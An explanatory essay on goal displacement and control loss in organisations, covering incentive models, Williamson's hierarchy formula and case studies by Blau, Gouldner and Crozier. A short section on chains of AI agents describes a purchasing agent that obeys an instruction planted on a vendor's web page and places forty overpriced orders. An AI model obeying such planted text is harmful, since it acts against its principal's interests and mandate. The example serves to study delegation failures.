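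An invented café by the sea illustrates the difference. Its profit depends on the weather and on the manager's effort at serving and at training staff. The owner can measure drinks sold, which depend on serving and the weather, or use an inspector's score, which depends equally on serving and training, plus the inspector's random mistakes. Over the past year, the manager's effort at each task stayed the same from week to week, so only the weather changed the profit. Drinks sold therefore correlated perfectly with profit, while the inspector's score had no correlation with it.

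The owner now pays a bonus. Suppose a unit of extra effort on either task adds 1 to profit, and t units of extra effort on a task cost the manager t²/2. With the best bonus on drinks, the manager adds one unit of serving and no training, for a gain of 1 − ½ = ½. With the best bonus on the inspector's score, he adds one unit of each, for a gain of 2 − 1 = 1. The measure with no correlation yields twice the gain of the one with a perfect correlation, provided the manager does not mind the inspector's mistakes.

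With costs of this form, there is a simple expression for the share of the possible gain that the best bonus achieves. If effort on the two tasks changes the goal by d₁ and d₂ per unit, and the measure by y₁ and y₂, the share is

(d₁y₁ + d₂y₂)² / [(d₁² + d₂²)(y₁² + y₂²)].

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of responses. For drinks sold it is 1/(2 × 1), or one half, and for the inspector's score it is 1.

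The insurer's count of complaints failed the same test. It fell when clerks paid more accurately, but it also fell when they overpaid, which did not improve accuracy. Past data might not have revealed this, because clerks had less reason to overpay before anyone counted complaints.

Risk still matters to a manager who dislikes it, so a very erratic inspector could make drinks the better choice. But this part of the theory has less support. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not confirmed that pay depends less on results when results are riskier.

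### Alternatives to a bonus

In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) predicts that complex jobs will typically lack explicit performance pay, because people in them have many ways to shift their effort. A principal who gives up the bonus can still influence the agent in other ways.

An employer can restrict activities that compete with the work he wants done. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that forbidding a competing activity encourages the main task much as paying for that task would. A firm can let a salesman on commission run private errands during the day, since the commission gives him a reason to return to selling. An official on a fixed salary has no such incentive, so his employer has more reason to restrict him. On this account, some of the rules that Merton saw in bureaucracies exist because nobody can measure the work well.

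The principal can also give the measurable tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the unmeasurable ones to another on a salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated. It is hard, for example, to make one worker responsible for running a machine fast and another for not wearing it out. In that case it may help to sell the machine to the worker, who then bears the loss if he neglects it.

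Holmstrom and Milgrom see this pattern in fast food. A franchise holder keeps at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties and has a stake in the restaurant's future value, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus. They also cite research that found makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Both findings fit the model, but they show which contracts firms choose, not whether workers shift their effort. Records from schools and hospitals are more direct evidence of such shifts.

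Finally, a superior can judge the agent's work as a whole and reward the agent accordingly. No court can enforce a promise to pay for an agent's good judgement or helpfulness, so the firm may be tempted to break it. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model (*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, 1993), the firm keeps its promise because it values the continuing relationship. Better objective measures can make that relationship more valuable, and the best contract may then rely more on the superior's judgement.

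### If the agent cares about the goal

The self-interested agent in these models wants money, dislikes effort beyond a certain point, and has no professional norms that would make him ashamed to neglect half his job. Even a flat salary works only if he has a little goodwill, because he gains nothing by dividing his hours as asked. If he found task 2 slightly duller, he would spend all 10 hours on task 1, and the value would be 0 even with no bonus. The bonus can also be something other than money, such as promotion in the case of the captain at the bridge.

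The worked example changes if the agent cares about the result. Suppose each unit of value is worth as much to him as 0.3 in pay. An hour on task 2 that matches an hour already spent on task 1 adds 10 units of value, which are worth 3 to him. Spending that hour on task 1 instead would earn him a bonus of only 2, so he divides his time equally between the tasks. With the bonus, he works 12.5 hours in total and produces 62.5 units of value. Without it, he would work 11.5 hours and produce 57.5. The bonus therefore adds 5 units, whereas it destroyed all the value when the agent was selfish.

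The balance holds as long as he values a unit of the result at more than 0.2. An employer could therefore try to hire people who care about whatever it cannot measure. Chaigneau and a co-author (2026) find that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean toward the poorly measured part of the job. The firm can then reward the measured part strongly without the manager neglecting the rest. They suggest that this is why some companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who share those goals but tie little of the executives' pay to meeting them. The strategy requires the firm to recognise such people, and applicants have a reason to pretend to share its goals.

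*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the accounting literature after Kerr for treating measurement and pay as enough to produce the desired behaviour, and for neglecting a company's other influences on its staff. The worked example leaves out one such influence by assuming that the bonus does not change how much the agent cares about the result. If a year of working for the bonus reduced his concern from 0.3 to 0.1, he would abandon task 2, and the value would fall from 62.5 to 0. This would be closer to the change Merton described.

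## Models of hierarchy: how much intent reaches the bottom

The incentive models above have one principal and one agent, but most orders in a large organisation pass through several ranks. Control loss is the share of a superior's intent that people at the bottom do not carry out. Some of it comes from officials who pursue their own interests, and some from honest people who misunderstand their orders or, like the lieutenant at the bridge, are never told the purpose.

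### Distortion at each rank

The economist Gordon Tullock spent nine years in the US Foreign Service before publishing *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. He compared a hierarchy to "whispering down the lane", the game in which children pass a message along a line. Haeffele and Hobson, writing for Econlib, quote his claim that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Tullock also warned that some tasks require a hierarchy too large to achieve the coordination they need.

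Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction* describes Tullock's remedy as letting people further down make more of the decisions. Messages then pass through fewer people and can be simpler, but those making the decisions need a reason to pursue the organisation's goals instead of their own. Tullock therefore proposed random checks, because a subordinate who doesn't know which part of his work his superior will examine has less reason to neglect any of it.

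*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) gave more weight to officials' motives. An order from the top is general, so each official has to work out what it means for his own subordinates. Downs argued that he interprets it to benefit himself, his section or a policy he believes in, so some authority leaks away at every level. Suppose a minister orders an agency to shorten its queues. A department head who wants promotion treats this as a reason to hire more staff. One of his managers, who wants to avoid disruption, has the new staff record waiting times on a new form. Both can say they are carrying out the minister's order, but the queues are as long as before.

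Downs thought that if such distortions accumulate over many levels, most of what low-level officials do may be unrelated to the goals of those at the top. Reports are also distorted on their way up, and give senior officials too optimistic a picture. Superiors can find out how much the official channel distorts information by keeping duplicate channels and bypassing the intermediate ranks, although this looks wasteful. Downs offered all this as hypotheses, without data.

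### A fixed fraction at each step

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned the argument into a formula. It needs three symbols:

- α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. It lies between 0 and 1.
- n is the number of levels, so an order passes through n − 1 steps.
- A is the fraction of the original intent that survives to the bottom.

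If every step has the same α, then

A = α^(n−1),

and the control loss is 1 − A. At 0.9 a step, about 59 per cent of the intent remains after five steps, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59. The table gives the surviving share for other values.

| α at each step | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
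| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Williamson's evidence for loss at each step came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one case, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version (recounted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, 2015). Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. These experiments show that copying errors can accumulate, but they are a poor guide to the size of α in an office, where a subordinate can ask what an order meant and may be able to check the original information directly.

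Williamson added a limit on attention. When a firm adds a level, its top executive cannot absorb what the new units know and still keep all the detail he had before. His instructions to each unit become less detailed and pass through more people. He would lose some control even if everyone shared his goals, and more if they did not.

Williamson used the formula to explain why firms do not grow for ever. In an invented firm, each manager has ten subordinates and earns twice as much as they do. A production worker earns 1 and would produce output worth 2, after the cost of materials, if he served the firm's purpose perfectly. With five levels, the firm has 10,000 production workers and a total wage bill of 12,496. At an α of 0.9, 66 per cent of the intent reaches the production workers after four steps, so the output is worth 13,122 and the profit is 626. A sixth level would give the firm 100,000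 production workers, but only 59 per cent of the intent would reach them. Output would be worth 118,098, wages would cost 124,992, and the firm would lose money.

The model's prediction that a firm's size has a limit is more robust than its estimate of that limit. If α were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the same firm would do best with ten levels and a billion production workers. Nobody knows α to within 0.05, so a real firm cannot use the formula to decide when to stop growing.

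The firm could also reduce the number of levels by giving each manager more subordinates. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. But a manager with ten has less time for each subordinate, which may lower α. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used a later version of Williamson's model to simulate other remedies in hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels. It recommends mentoring for large organisations with low turnover, and a second, parallel hierarchy for small organisations or those with high turnover.

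### Whether employees know when they are watched

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the limit on a firm's size depends on how superiors supervise. They treated the lost fraction as effort that employees withhold. The height of the hierarchy may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but not if they can't.

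Suppose a manager watches each of eight supervisors for one hour of an eight-hour day, and each supervisor is meant to watch eight workers for an hour each. If people work only when they know someone is watching, each supervisor does only one hour of supervision. That gives each worker seven and a half minutes of supervision, and so seven and a half minutes of work. With one more level, workers at the bottom would work for less than a minute. If nobody can tell when a check is coming, the threat of losing a good wage may keep people at every level working all day. This supports Tullock's case for random checks.

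Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that Calvo and Wellisz equate control with effort, whereas Williamson also cared whether the effort went in the right direction. Secret inspections would keep the lieutenant at the bridge awake, but he would not learn from them that the column had gone to the ford. They also cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Even if Calvo and Wellisz's result holds, it covers only shirking. Better monitoring does not help an honest subordinate who has misunderstood his order unless the inspector also compares the work with its purpose.

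### When communication changes over time

In Williamson's model, α stays the same from year to year. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it vary in a simulation of one boss and one worker, both honest and hard-working. The boss gives orders and asks questions that are only as good as what she already knows. Random noise garbles her messages. The worker answers the question as he understood it and adds a little that she did not ask for. Noise garbles his answer too, and the boss bases her next orders and questions on what she receives.

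The article reports ten runs of 100 decision periods each. In eight, control collapsed suddenly, unpredictably and permanently. In the other two, it stayed high but collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. The researchers conclude that every organisation will eventually become uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because its leaders will no longer know enough to diagnose what is wrong.

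This conclusion depends on one exponent. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of the worker's answer was proportional to the quality of the question, and control varied but never collapsed. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2.

This matters so much because the exponent enlarges any existing shortfall each round. In the printed program, the worker's unrequested information adds 0.3 percentage points of quality each round. Leaving aside new noise, a shortfall of 1 per cent grows to 1.2 per cent and the information reduces it to 0.9, while a shortfall of 2 per cent grows to 2.4 and is reduced only to 2.1. Once noise has pushed the shortfall above about 1.5 per cent, it tends to keep growing. Without the exponent, the information would gradually repair a shortfall of any size.

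The researchers justify the exponent by citing experiments by Bartlett and others in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. These experiments support some curve of this kind, but not the value of 1.2, or the assumption that the boss receives the same small amount of extra information however strange her results look. A real boss might respond to strange results by visiting the shop floor. The researchers accept that other sources of information, such as the works councils that Unilever encouraged in the Netherlands, can postpone a collapse but not prevent it. They also say that their model proves nothing, and that a prediction of failure without a date cannot be directly falsified.

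### Chains of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools or machinery. One agent, the orchestrator, may divide a task among others, which may delegate again. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Williamson's kind of arithmetic to such chains. If each step loses a share ε of the principal's intent, the loss after k steps is

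1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If each step loses 3 per cent of the intent that reaches it, the total loss is 14.1 per cent after five steps and 26.3 per cent after ten.

These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The book, a preprint of October 2026, calls the calculation a conceptual model and lists how losses compound in real chains among its open questions. Researchers have begun to measure such losses in experiments where AI agents delegate to one another. The book also defines 1 − ε as the probability that a step preserves the intent, but then treats the result as the share of intent lost. The difference affects the remedy, because better messages would help if every order lost a seventh of its intent, whereas someone would need to catch the bad orders if one in seven were ruined and the rest were carried out perfectly.

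Darapaneni and colleagues assume that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so Downs's explanation would not apply to it. They attribute the loss of intent to three other causes. The principal cannot write down the full objective, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal observes results but not the reasoning behind them. In their example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It obeys and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review.

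They recommend that no agent receive wider authority than whoever delegated to it. This limits the damage a misunderstanding can do but does not make one less likely. The purchasing agent stayed within its limit on each order. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes judging delegated work by whether it followed the principal's mandate as well as whether the task succeeded. By that standard, the forty orders were failures even if all the supplies arrived.

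### A commander with two objectives

The formulas so far imply that a small loss of intent produces a small error in action. Smith and Dodd (2011), in *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives*, describe a case in which it can reverse the action. A British field commander has an immediate mission, such as taking a district, and must also serve a wider campaign that depends on public trust. More force helps the mission and harms the campaign. He chooses the intensity of force, d, that maximises

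V(d) = r·P₁(d) − P₂(d).

P₁ rises from 0 to 1 as more force brings the mission closer to complete success, and P₂ rises from 0 to 1 as that force does more damage to the campaign. r reflects how much weight he gives the mission relative to the campaign, and how much he expects he could achieve on each. Smith and Dodd call the logarithm of r his "daring".

If moderate force achieves most of the mission without doing most of the damage, the best choice is a compromise, and a slightly more daring commander uses slightly more force. But if moderate force does most of the damage without achieving most of the mission, V has two peaks, one at low intensity and one at high intensity. A compromise between them is worse than either. As the commander becomes more daring, the best choice stays near the low-intensity peak until the high-intensity peak becomes higher, then jumps to it.

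Smith and Dodd illustrate this with a battle group that has a fixed time to evacuate civilians from two districts of a city and secure two others. The commander must decide at the start how much time to allow for delays in each task. To see why the total matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that each task has a 20 per cent chance of success if he allows one hour for delays, 70 per cent with two, 90 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four.

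A commander with four hours who values the fighting and the evacuation equally does best to spend two hours on each, which gives each a 70 per cent chance of success. He would move a third hour to the fighting only if he gave it more than 71 per cent of the weight, and the fourth only if he gave it more than 80 per cent. With only two hours, an equal split gives each task a 20 per cent chance, while spending both hours on one task gives that task a 70 per cent chance. Raising the weight on the fighting from 49 to 51 per cent would therefore move both hours from the evacuation to the fighting.

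Two neighbouring officers with almost the same training and orders could therefore do opposite things, and neither would have displaced a goal. Their superior gave each of them two objectives and too little time for both. Smith and Dodd advise superiors to allow enough time for both tasks, or to make the order of priority part of the mission. If securing the districts counts as a success only once the civilians are out, finishing the evacuation first is best however daring the commander is. The model assumes that the commander weighs the odds consistently. Smith and Dodd report that competent officers were largely consistent in simulated exercises, but that this kind of conflict could make them less so.

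### What a single fraction leaves out

Williamson's α represents intent as a single quantity, but an organisation can control one thing tightly and another not at all. In the 1980s one of the two researchers behind the 2015 simulation came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone. All work had stopped after a few months because the local government had not supplied the promised transport, yet the foreign experts were still there two or three years later. He thought the project's budget was probably in perfect order, since the agency controlled spending strictly. A single α that averaged the control of spending with the control of the work would not describe that project usefully.

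Multiplying by the same fraction at each step also assumes that every rank loses a new part of what is left. But officers with the same training may all misread the same part of an order. Suppose an order has 100 details and their training leads them all to misunderstand the same ten. The first officer gets those ten wrong, the other four pass on the remaining 90 correctly, and 90 per cent of the order survives five steps instead of 59 per cent.

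Conflicts of interest need not accumulate from one level to the next either. In Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister delegates to a senior officer, who decides how much to delegate to a better-informed subordinate. The arrangement is efficient only if the senior officer's bias lies between the minister's position and the subordinate's. The effect of a middle rank therefore depends on who holds it and cannot be inferred from the number of levels.

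Subordinates can also repair an order by checking it with their superior, as Sherman did when he sent Grant his plan. The economists Marris and Mueller built a rival model in 1980 that allowed for monitoring to correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can never be more faithful than its original, but their argument applies only to a subordinate who has nothing but the copy. If checking corrected half the errors at each step, α would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and 77 per cent of the intent would survive five steps. Experiments that compare a commander's decisions with his subordinates' can measure α for a single step.

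Sometimes the order itself is wrong. In 2003 Paul Bremer, who headed the American-led administration in Iraq, dismissed thousands of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from government and military posts. According to Coyne, Major General David Petraeus defied the order and created employment programmes for some of them because he wanted their help with reconstruction. Bremer's administration saw this as undermining its authority. Petraeus's programmes were control loss because they departed from the order, but they may have served the goal of rebuilding Iraq better than the order did. Loyal subordinates can also misjudge what the organisation needs. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe workers who sacrifice quality to raise output because they think the firm needs volume, while its managers know that poor quality is driving customers away.

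## Case studies and surveys of officials

Formal models assume a reason why people depart from a goal. To find out what the reasons are, sociologists have watched people work in organisations, interviewed them and read their files. Researchers can follow the steps by which one goal replaces another, but they can't tell how often this happens, because they usually study only one or two organisations and tend to choose ones where they expect to find it.

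### When the organisation becomes the goal

Robert Michels, a German sociologist who had been active in the socialist movement, described goal displacement almost thirty years before Merton. His *Political Parties* (1911) dealt mainly with the German Social Democratic Party, which wanted to abolish capitalism and prided itself on its internal democracy. Michels reasoned that if leaders escaped their members' control even there, they would do so almost anywhere.

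A party of that size needed full-time officials, newspapers and money. Many of the officials had been manual workers, and losing their posts could have sent them back to the factory. They knew the party's business better than the members did and controlled its press, so the members could rarely replace them. In time the leaders began to avoid any action that might provoke the government into suppressing the party, even though this meant putting off the socialism they had built it to achieve.

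Merton's typical official follows rules that his superiors wrote. In Michels's party, the leaders were the members' agents, so the displacement began with the leaders, and written rules played little part in it.

In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund the war, after years of campaigning against militarism. Michels took the vote as confirmation that the leaders would give up a principle to save the organisation. But many deputies also feared a Russian invasion, and the vote alone does not show which motive decided it.

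In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier sums up Michels's "iron law" as the dilemma that a democratic movement can act only through a bureaucratic organisation, which destroys democratic values. Crozier quotes the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner's complaint that writers of this school insisted bureaucracy was inevitable when they could have explained how to mitigate it. The complaint is fair, because close study of one party, though it can show that leaders sometimes behave this way, is not enough to establish a law.

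Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) shows how delegation can give part of an organisation a goal of its own. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and promoted better farming in a poor region of the American South. It had a policy of working through local institutions, and left much of its farm programme to the agricultural colleges and their county advisers, who had close ties with the better-off farmers. The authority's agricultural staff came to defend these partners' interests inside the agency, sometimes against other federal programmes meant for poorer farmers.

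Selznick called the arrangement co-optation: giving possible opponents a share in decisions so that they will support the organisation. It helped the authority survive in a region suspicious of Washington, but the authority took on its partners' aims along with their support. Crozier, borrowing from March and Simon, finds a feedback loop in the case. An agency hands decisions to specialists because they have the technical knowledge. The specialists become narrower and more protective of their group, and outside interests encourage them. The agency then responds to the resulting problems by appointing more specialists.

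An official in the farm programme could have applied every rule flexibly and still have steered the agency toward the wrong farmers. Merton's argument about attachment to rules does not cover him, because he is loyal to a part of the organisation and its allies.

To explain why such divisions don't split an organisation, Selznick pointed to co-optation and to an ideology that the authority spread among staff at every level, which secured a minimum of loyalty to the whole. The ideology resembles the shared implicit intent that armies try to build through training. But staff who believe in working through local institutions may find it hard to object when those institutions serve only some local people.

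### Counting placements

Peter Blau, in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), described a state employment agency whose interviewers matched job-seekers with vacancies. At first the agency counted only interviews, so interviewers did as many as they could and spent too little time finding jobs for clients. Managers then added other measures, including how many clients each interviewer referred to employers and how many were hired. The interviewers worked harder at finding jobs, but some also hid vacancy notices from colleagues so that they could fill the jobs with their own clients.

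Blau compared two sections that did similar work. In the more competitive section, the interviewers who hoarded notices most had the best individual records. In the other section they shared notices, and as a group they filled a larger proportion of their vacancies. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two interviewers each receive ten vacancies a week:

- If both keep their notices to themselves, each fills six.
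- If both share, every vacancy has more candidates and each fills eight.
- If only one shares, the one who hoards fills nine and the other five.

An interviewer who hoards vacancies adds one placement to his own count, whatever his colleague does. When both hoard, they fill 12 vacancies between them instead of 16. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus does harm because part of the job is not measured. Here the agency counts every placement correctly, and the harm comes from crediting each placement to one person when it depends on several.

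The competitive section's supervisor relied more on the figures when he rated his staff, and its interviewers had less secure jobs. The other section's interviewers also shared a professional outlook. There were about a dozen interviewers in all, so Blau could not separate the effect of the figures from the effects of security and training.

In *Formal Organization*, Blau later argued more generally that judging people by performance records changes how work groups are structured and reverses the usual direction of contact between superior and subordinate. A supervisor who has performance figures has less need to go and check on his staff, so they are more likely to come to him.

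### Insecurity and rigidity

Blau also studied a federal agency whose agents inspected firms for breaches of the law. He concluded that officials who clung to procedure did so mainly because they felt insecure with their superiors and colleagues. Officials who felt secure were more willing to adapt a procedure and less troubled when it changed. Merton had expected lifelong security to make officials timid, but Blau saw rigidity more as a symptom of anxiety.

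The two claims are easier to reconcile if security has more than one meaning. An official who would forfeit his pension after one serious mistake has a reason to be careful, but he might describe his job as secure, as might an official who can use his judgement because his superior will not punish an honest mistake. Ability might also explain why the more secure officials Blau observed were more flexible. An agent who knows the regulations thoroughly has less to fear from his supervisor and knows which departures from them are harmless.

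Officials who feel free to depart from a rule do not always improve on it. *The Unbureaucratic Personality*, Leisha DeHart-Davis's study of why public employees bend rules, describes an example from Blau's employment agency. A rule set the minimum time before a jobless client could come back, but the receptionists in one division shortened it for some people. This raised the receptionists' morale because they felt they were helping. Their immediate supervisors defended the practice, but the head of the department objected because it flooded the division with clients and led to unequal treatment, in some instances by race. She restated the original procedure and eventually took away the receptionists' discretion.

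Cohen repeated Blau's study in a different branch of the agency and found worse conduct. State law required counsellors to report employers who refused to hire non-white applicants, but they failed to do so and even advised employers on how to discriminate without getting caught. They thought they were doing good by keeping important employers as clients and sparing applicants the cab fare to an interview they could not pass. The counsellors were flexible, well-meaning and attentive to each case, but following the rule more strictly would have served the law's purpose far better, which supports Merton's defence of impersonal treatment.

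### Whose rule it is

Gouldner led a research team in a gypsum company's mine and wallboard factory between 1948 and 1951. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, Talking About Organizations' notes to a podcast about the study, describes how the plant changed when a new manager replaced a venerable one who had tolerated small liberties. The new manager lacked the old manager's personal ties with the workers and relied more on formal rules.

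*Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (Gouldner, 1954) sorts rules by who wanted them and who enforced them. A mock rule comes from outside, and neither managers nor workers take it seriously. At the plant Gouldner studied, everyone ignored the no-smoking rule until the insurance company's inspector was due. A representative rule, such as the plant's safety rules, has the support of both sides, and people assumed that anyone who broke one was careless or had not understood it. A punishment-centred rule, such as the penalties for absence, is imposed by one side on the other, and managers assumed that workers broke these rules on purpose.

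The same plant contained all three kinds of rule, and Gouldner cautioned that "punishment-centred" described one aspect of the plant considered in isolation, not the whole factory. The men who obeyed safety rules because they agreed with them also smoked despite the no-smoking signs. This is a difficulty for an argument that bureaucratic structure in general produces one type of personality.

Foremen and workers can use punishment-centred rules for purposes that have little to do with the work. DeHart-Davis notes that the foremen Gouldner studied readily blamed the written rules for orders that their men resented. A foreman could also overlook a breach in return for cooperation, and the men could insist on a rule when it suited them. Crozier considers this Gouldner's decisive contribution, because it means that both sides may want a rule to bargain with.

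Gouldner also found a feedback loop. Rules reduced the tension caused by close supervision, because an order feels less personal when it comes from a rulebook. But the rules did not make workers care about the work, and workers could learn from them the least they had to do. Managers then saw low effort and supervised more closely, which brought back the tension.

Gouldner's distinction also helps explain why later studies disagree about how formal rules affect employees' attitudes. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, found these contradictions and distinguished enabling rules, which help people do their work, from coercive ones, which force effort and compliance. If a survey counts a useful checklist and a punitive attendance rule as the same amount of formality, their opposite effects can cancel out, or the result can depend on which kind of rule the workplace had.

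### Rules as protection and bargaining power

Crozier's evidence came from a large clerical agency and a state industrial monopoly in France. He chose organisations that people already considered bureaucratic in the unflattering sense, so his findings describe how such organisations work but not how common they are. He also warned that his data were specifically French.

In both organisations, staff moved from one main category to the next by open competitive examination, and seniority decided most postings and promotions within a category. The rules did not let superiors consider a person's past work, and they prescribed daily tasks in detail. A supervisor therefore had almost nothing to offer a good subordinate or withhold from a bad one, and his subordinates could put almost no pressure on him.

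Crozier thought people defended rules they complained about because they valued this safety. But keeping it meant that any question the rules did not settle had to go to someone too senior for the people affected to put pressure on. In the monopoly, the director and his assistant decided questions about the shop floor that they could not know at first hand, and the people with that knowledge had no power to decide them.

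Rules never covered everything, and the people who controlled what the rules left uncertain gained power. The monopoly's maintenance men and technical engineers had privileges because nobody could reduce their work to rules. Crozier found them more practical and more interested in results than anyone else, yet they resisted any change in the arrangement that made them indispensable.

Crozier explains goal displacement by group interests. When colleagues differ only in seniority, an employee can improve his position mainly through the success of his whole grade. Members of that grade gain by treating their own part of the work as an end in itself and as essential to everyone else. An official who insists on his procedure is doing what his colleagues expect, but the same insistence would damage his career in a firm where promotion depends on joining other groups and understanding wider aims.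 Crozier adds that many large private firms have impersonal tasks and petty regulations but little ritualism, Merton's term for keeping to the means and ignoring the goal.

He noticed that members of a grade gave strikingly similar answers on matters that affected their bargaining, and that their private opinions could differ from the official line they supported in public. This difference is better explained by calculation than by attachment to the rules, because people who had come to value a procedure for its own sake would have less reason to say different things in public and in private.

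A French form of protest, the *grève du zèle*, is even clearer. Employees slow their work to a standstill by following every regulation to the letter, which reminds managers that they depend on staff to make up for what the rules leave out. The tactic requires employees to know exactly how far the rules fall short of their purpose, although an observer who saw only their conduct might mistake them for Merton's over-devoted officials.

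Merton's explanation also wrongly predicts the attitude of some of Crozier's officials. The monopoly's lower supervisors had secure careers and promotion by seniority, which Merton considered the main sources of over-devotion. Yet most of them were uninvolved and took no pride in any of their work, even the paperwork that was entirely theirs. Only a handful of old-timers kept up the rituals. One director repeatedly joked to interviewers, "We are here to write reports and process papers", and called the service to the public a by-product. Crozier saw such formality mostly as a way for a man with little power to hide how futile his role was.

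Crozier defines a bureaucratic organisation as one that cannot correct its behaviour by learning from its mistakes. When a rule fails, the people in charge respond with a more detailed rule, because giving anyone discretion would bring back favouritism and personal power. Those who suffer from the failure, rather than asking for more freedom, use it to argue for stronger protection for themselves.

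This extends the loop that March and Simon drew from Merton's essay, and Crozier explains why the loop does not intensify indefinitely. Small adjustments are impossible, so problems accumulate until they force a crisis. For a short time personal authority replaces the rules, and someone at the top imposes a reform on the whole organisation, including the parts that were working well. Then routine returns, often with more centralisation than before. On this account, researchers would form very different pictures of the same office depending on whether they visited during a quiet decade or during the crisis.

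### Do bureaucracies make people rigid?

Case studies cannot show whether officials are more rigid than other people, because they cover only officials, but surveys can compare the two groups. For his 1971 article "Bureaucratic Man", the American sociologist Melvin Kohn used 1964 interviews with about 3,100 men in civilian jobs across the United States. He measured how bureaucratic an employer was by its number of levels of supervision. The interviews covered how much a man valued thinking for himself over conformity, how open he was to change, and how flexibly he reasoned. Interviewers asked, for example, what he would consider in choosing between two sites for a hamburger stand.

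Kohn found the reverse of what Merton's essay suggests. Men in bureaucratic organisations tended to be more open to new experience, more flexible in their thinking and more inclined to value self-direction. The differences were consistent but small, so a man's workplace would have been a poor predictor of how he thought.

Part of the difference arose because bureaucracies employed better-educated men, but Kohn attributed more of it to the conditions of their jobs. They had much better job security, somewhat higher pay, and more complex work than other men with the same education. Job security makes it less risky for a man to try something new, and solving varied problems gives him practice in thinking.

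All the interviews took place at one time, so the men in complex jobs might already have been flexible when they took them. In *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning* (1973), Kohn and Schooler tried to estimate the influence in each direction. They concluded that the complexity of a man's work affected his thinking decidedly more than his thinking affected the complexity of his work. They argue that a job changes people mainly through the demands it makes on them every day. But flexible and self-directed people also tend to move into more responsible jobs over time.

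Kohn's survey does not rule out Merton's argument, because it measured bureaucracy by levels of supervision rather than by written rules. A small licensing office with two levels can have more rules than a company with seven. Kohn's sample also included men in every kind of occupation, while Merton wrote about officials who apply rules to the public, so the survey could have missed an effect limited to counter clerks.

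Bozeman and Rainey (1998), in *Organizational Rules and the Bureaucratic Personality*, used a mail survey of managers in many public and private organisations to examine who thought their organisation needed more rules. Managers' answers were related to both personal factors, including how alienated they felt, and organisational factors, including how many records the organisation kept. Contrary to Bozeman and Rainey's expectations, managers in private organisations, mostly business firms, were more likely to want more rules than managers in public agencies.

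A manager can be attached to existing rules without wanting more. For example, a public manager who has 100 rules and would like 90 still prefers a more rule-bound office than a business manager who has 50 and would like 60. Rainey and Bozeman's review of surveys comparing the two sectors gives some reason to doubt that a difference in the number of existing rules explains the whole result, because public and business managers did not differ in how formalised they thought their organisations were. But public managers reported much tighter constraints from personnel and purchasing rules, and anyone who answered with those in mind could well have thought there were enough rules already.

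### Who bends rules

DeHart-Davis compares the bureaucratic personality to Sasquatch, the ape-like creature of North American legend, because scholars keep invoking it but surveys rarely find it. She studied the opposite tendency, a willingness to bend rules. After interviewing 90 employees of four cities in the American Midwest, she sent a questionnaire to all the cities' employees. She received 645 responses, with an average response rate of 49 per cent.

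She expected rule-bending to be more common among employees who were nonconformist, willing to take risks, or strongly committed to public service. She also expected more of it where employees faced red tape, meaning rules that impose a burden without achieving their purpose. She expected less of it where there were many written rules or where superiors made most decisions. This table compares her expectations with the results.

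| Factor | Expected effect on willingness to bend rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconformity | More | More |
| Willingness to take risks | More | More |
| Commitment to public service | More | Less |
| Many written rules | Less | Less |
| Centralised decisions | Less | More |
| Red tape | More | More |

The employees most committed to serving the public were less willing than others to bend the rules. This result is the most useful for assessing Merton's argument, because if following rules usually meant forgetting their purpose, these employees should have been the most willing to bend them. Many may have thought that the rules served the public, or that treating everyone alike was part of the service.

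The result for centralisation fits Crozier's account. When the people who make decisions are far from the work, those doing the work have more occasions to get round unsuitable instructions. The result could also mean that managers centralise decisions because their staff bend rules. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it recorded what employees said they were willing to do, at one time, and about half of those approached did not answer.

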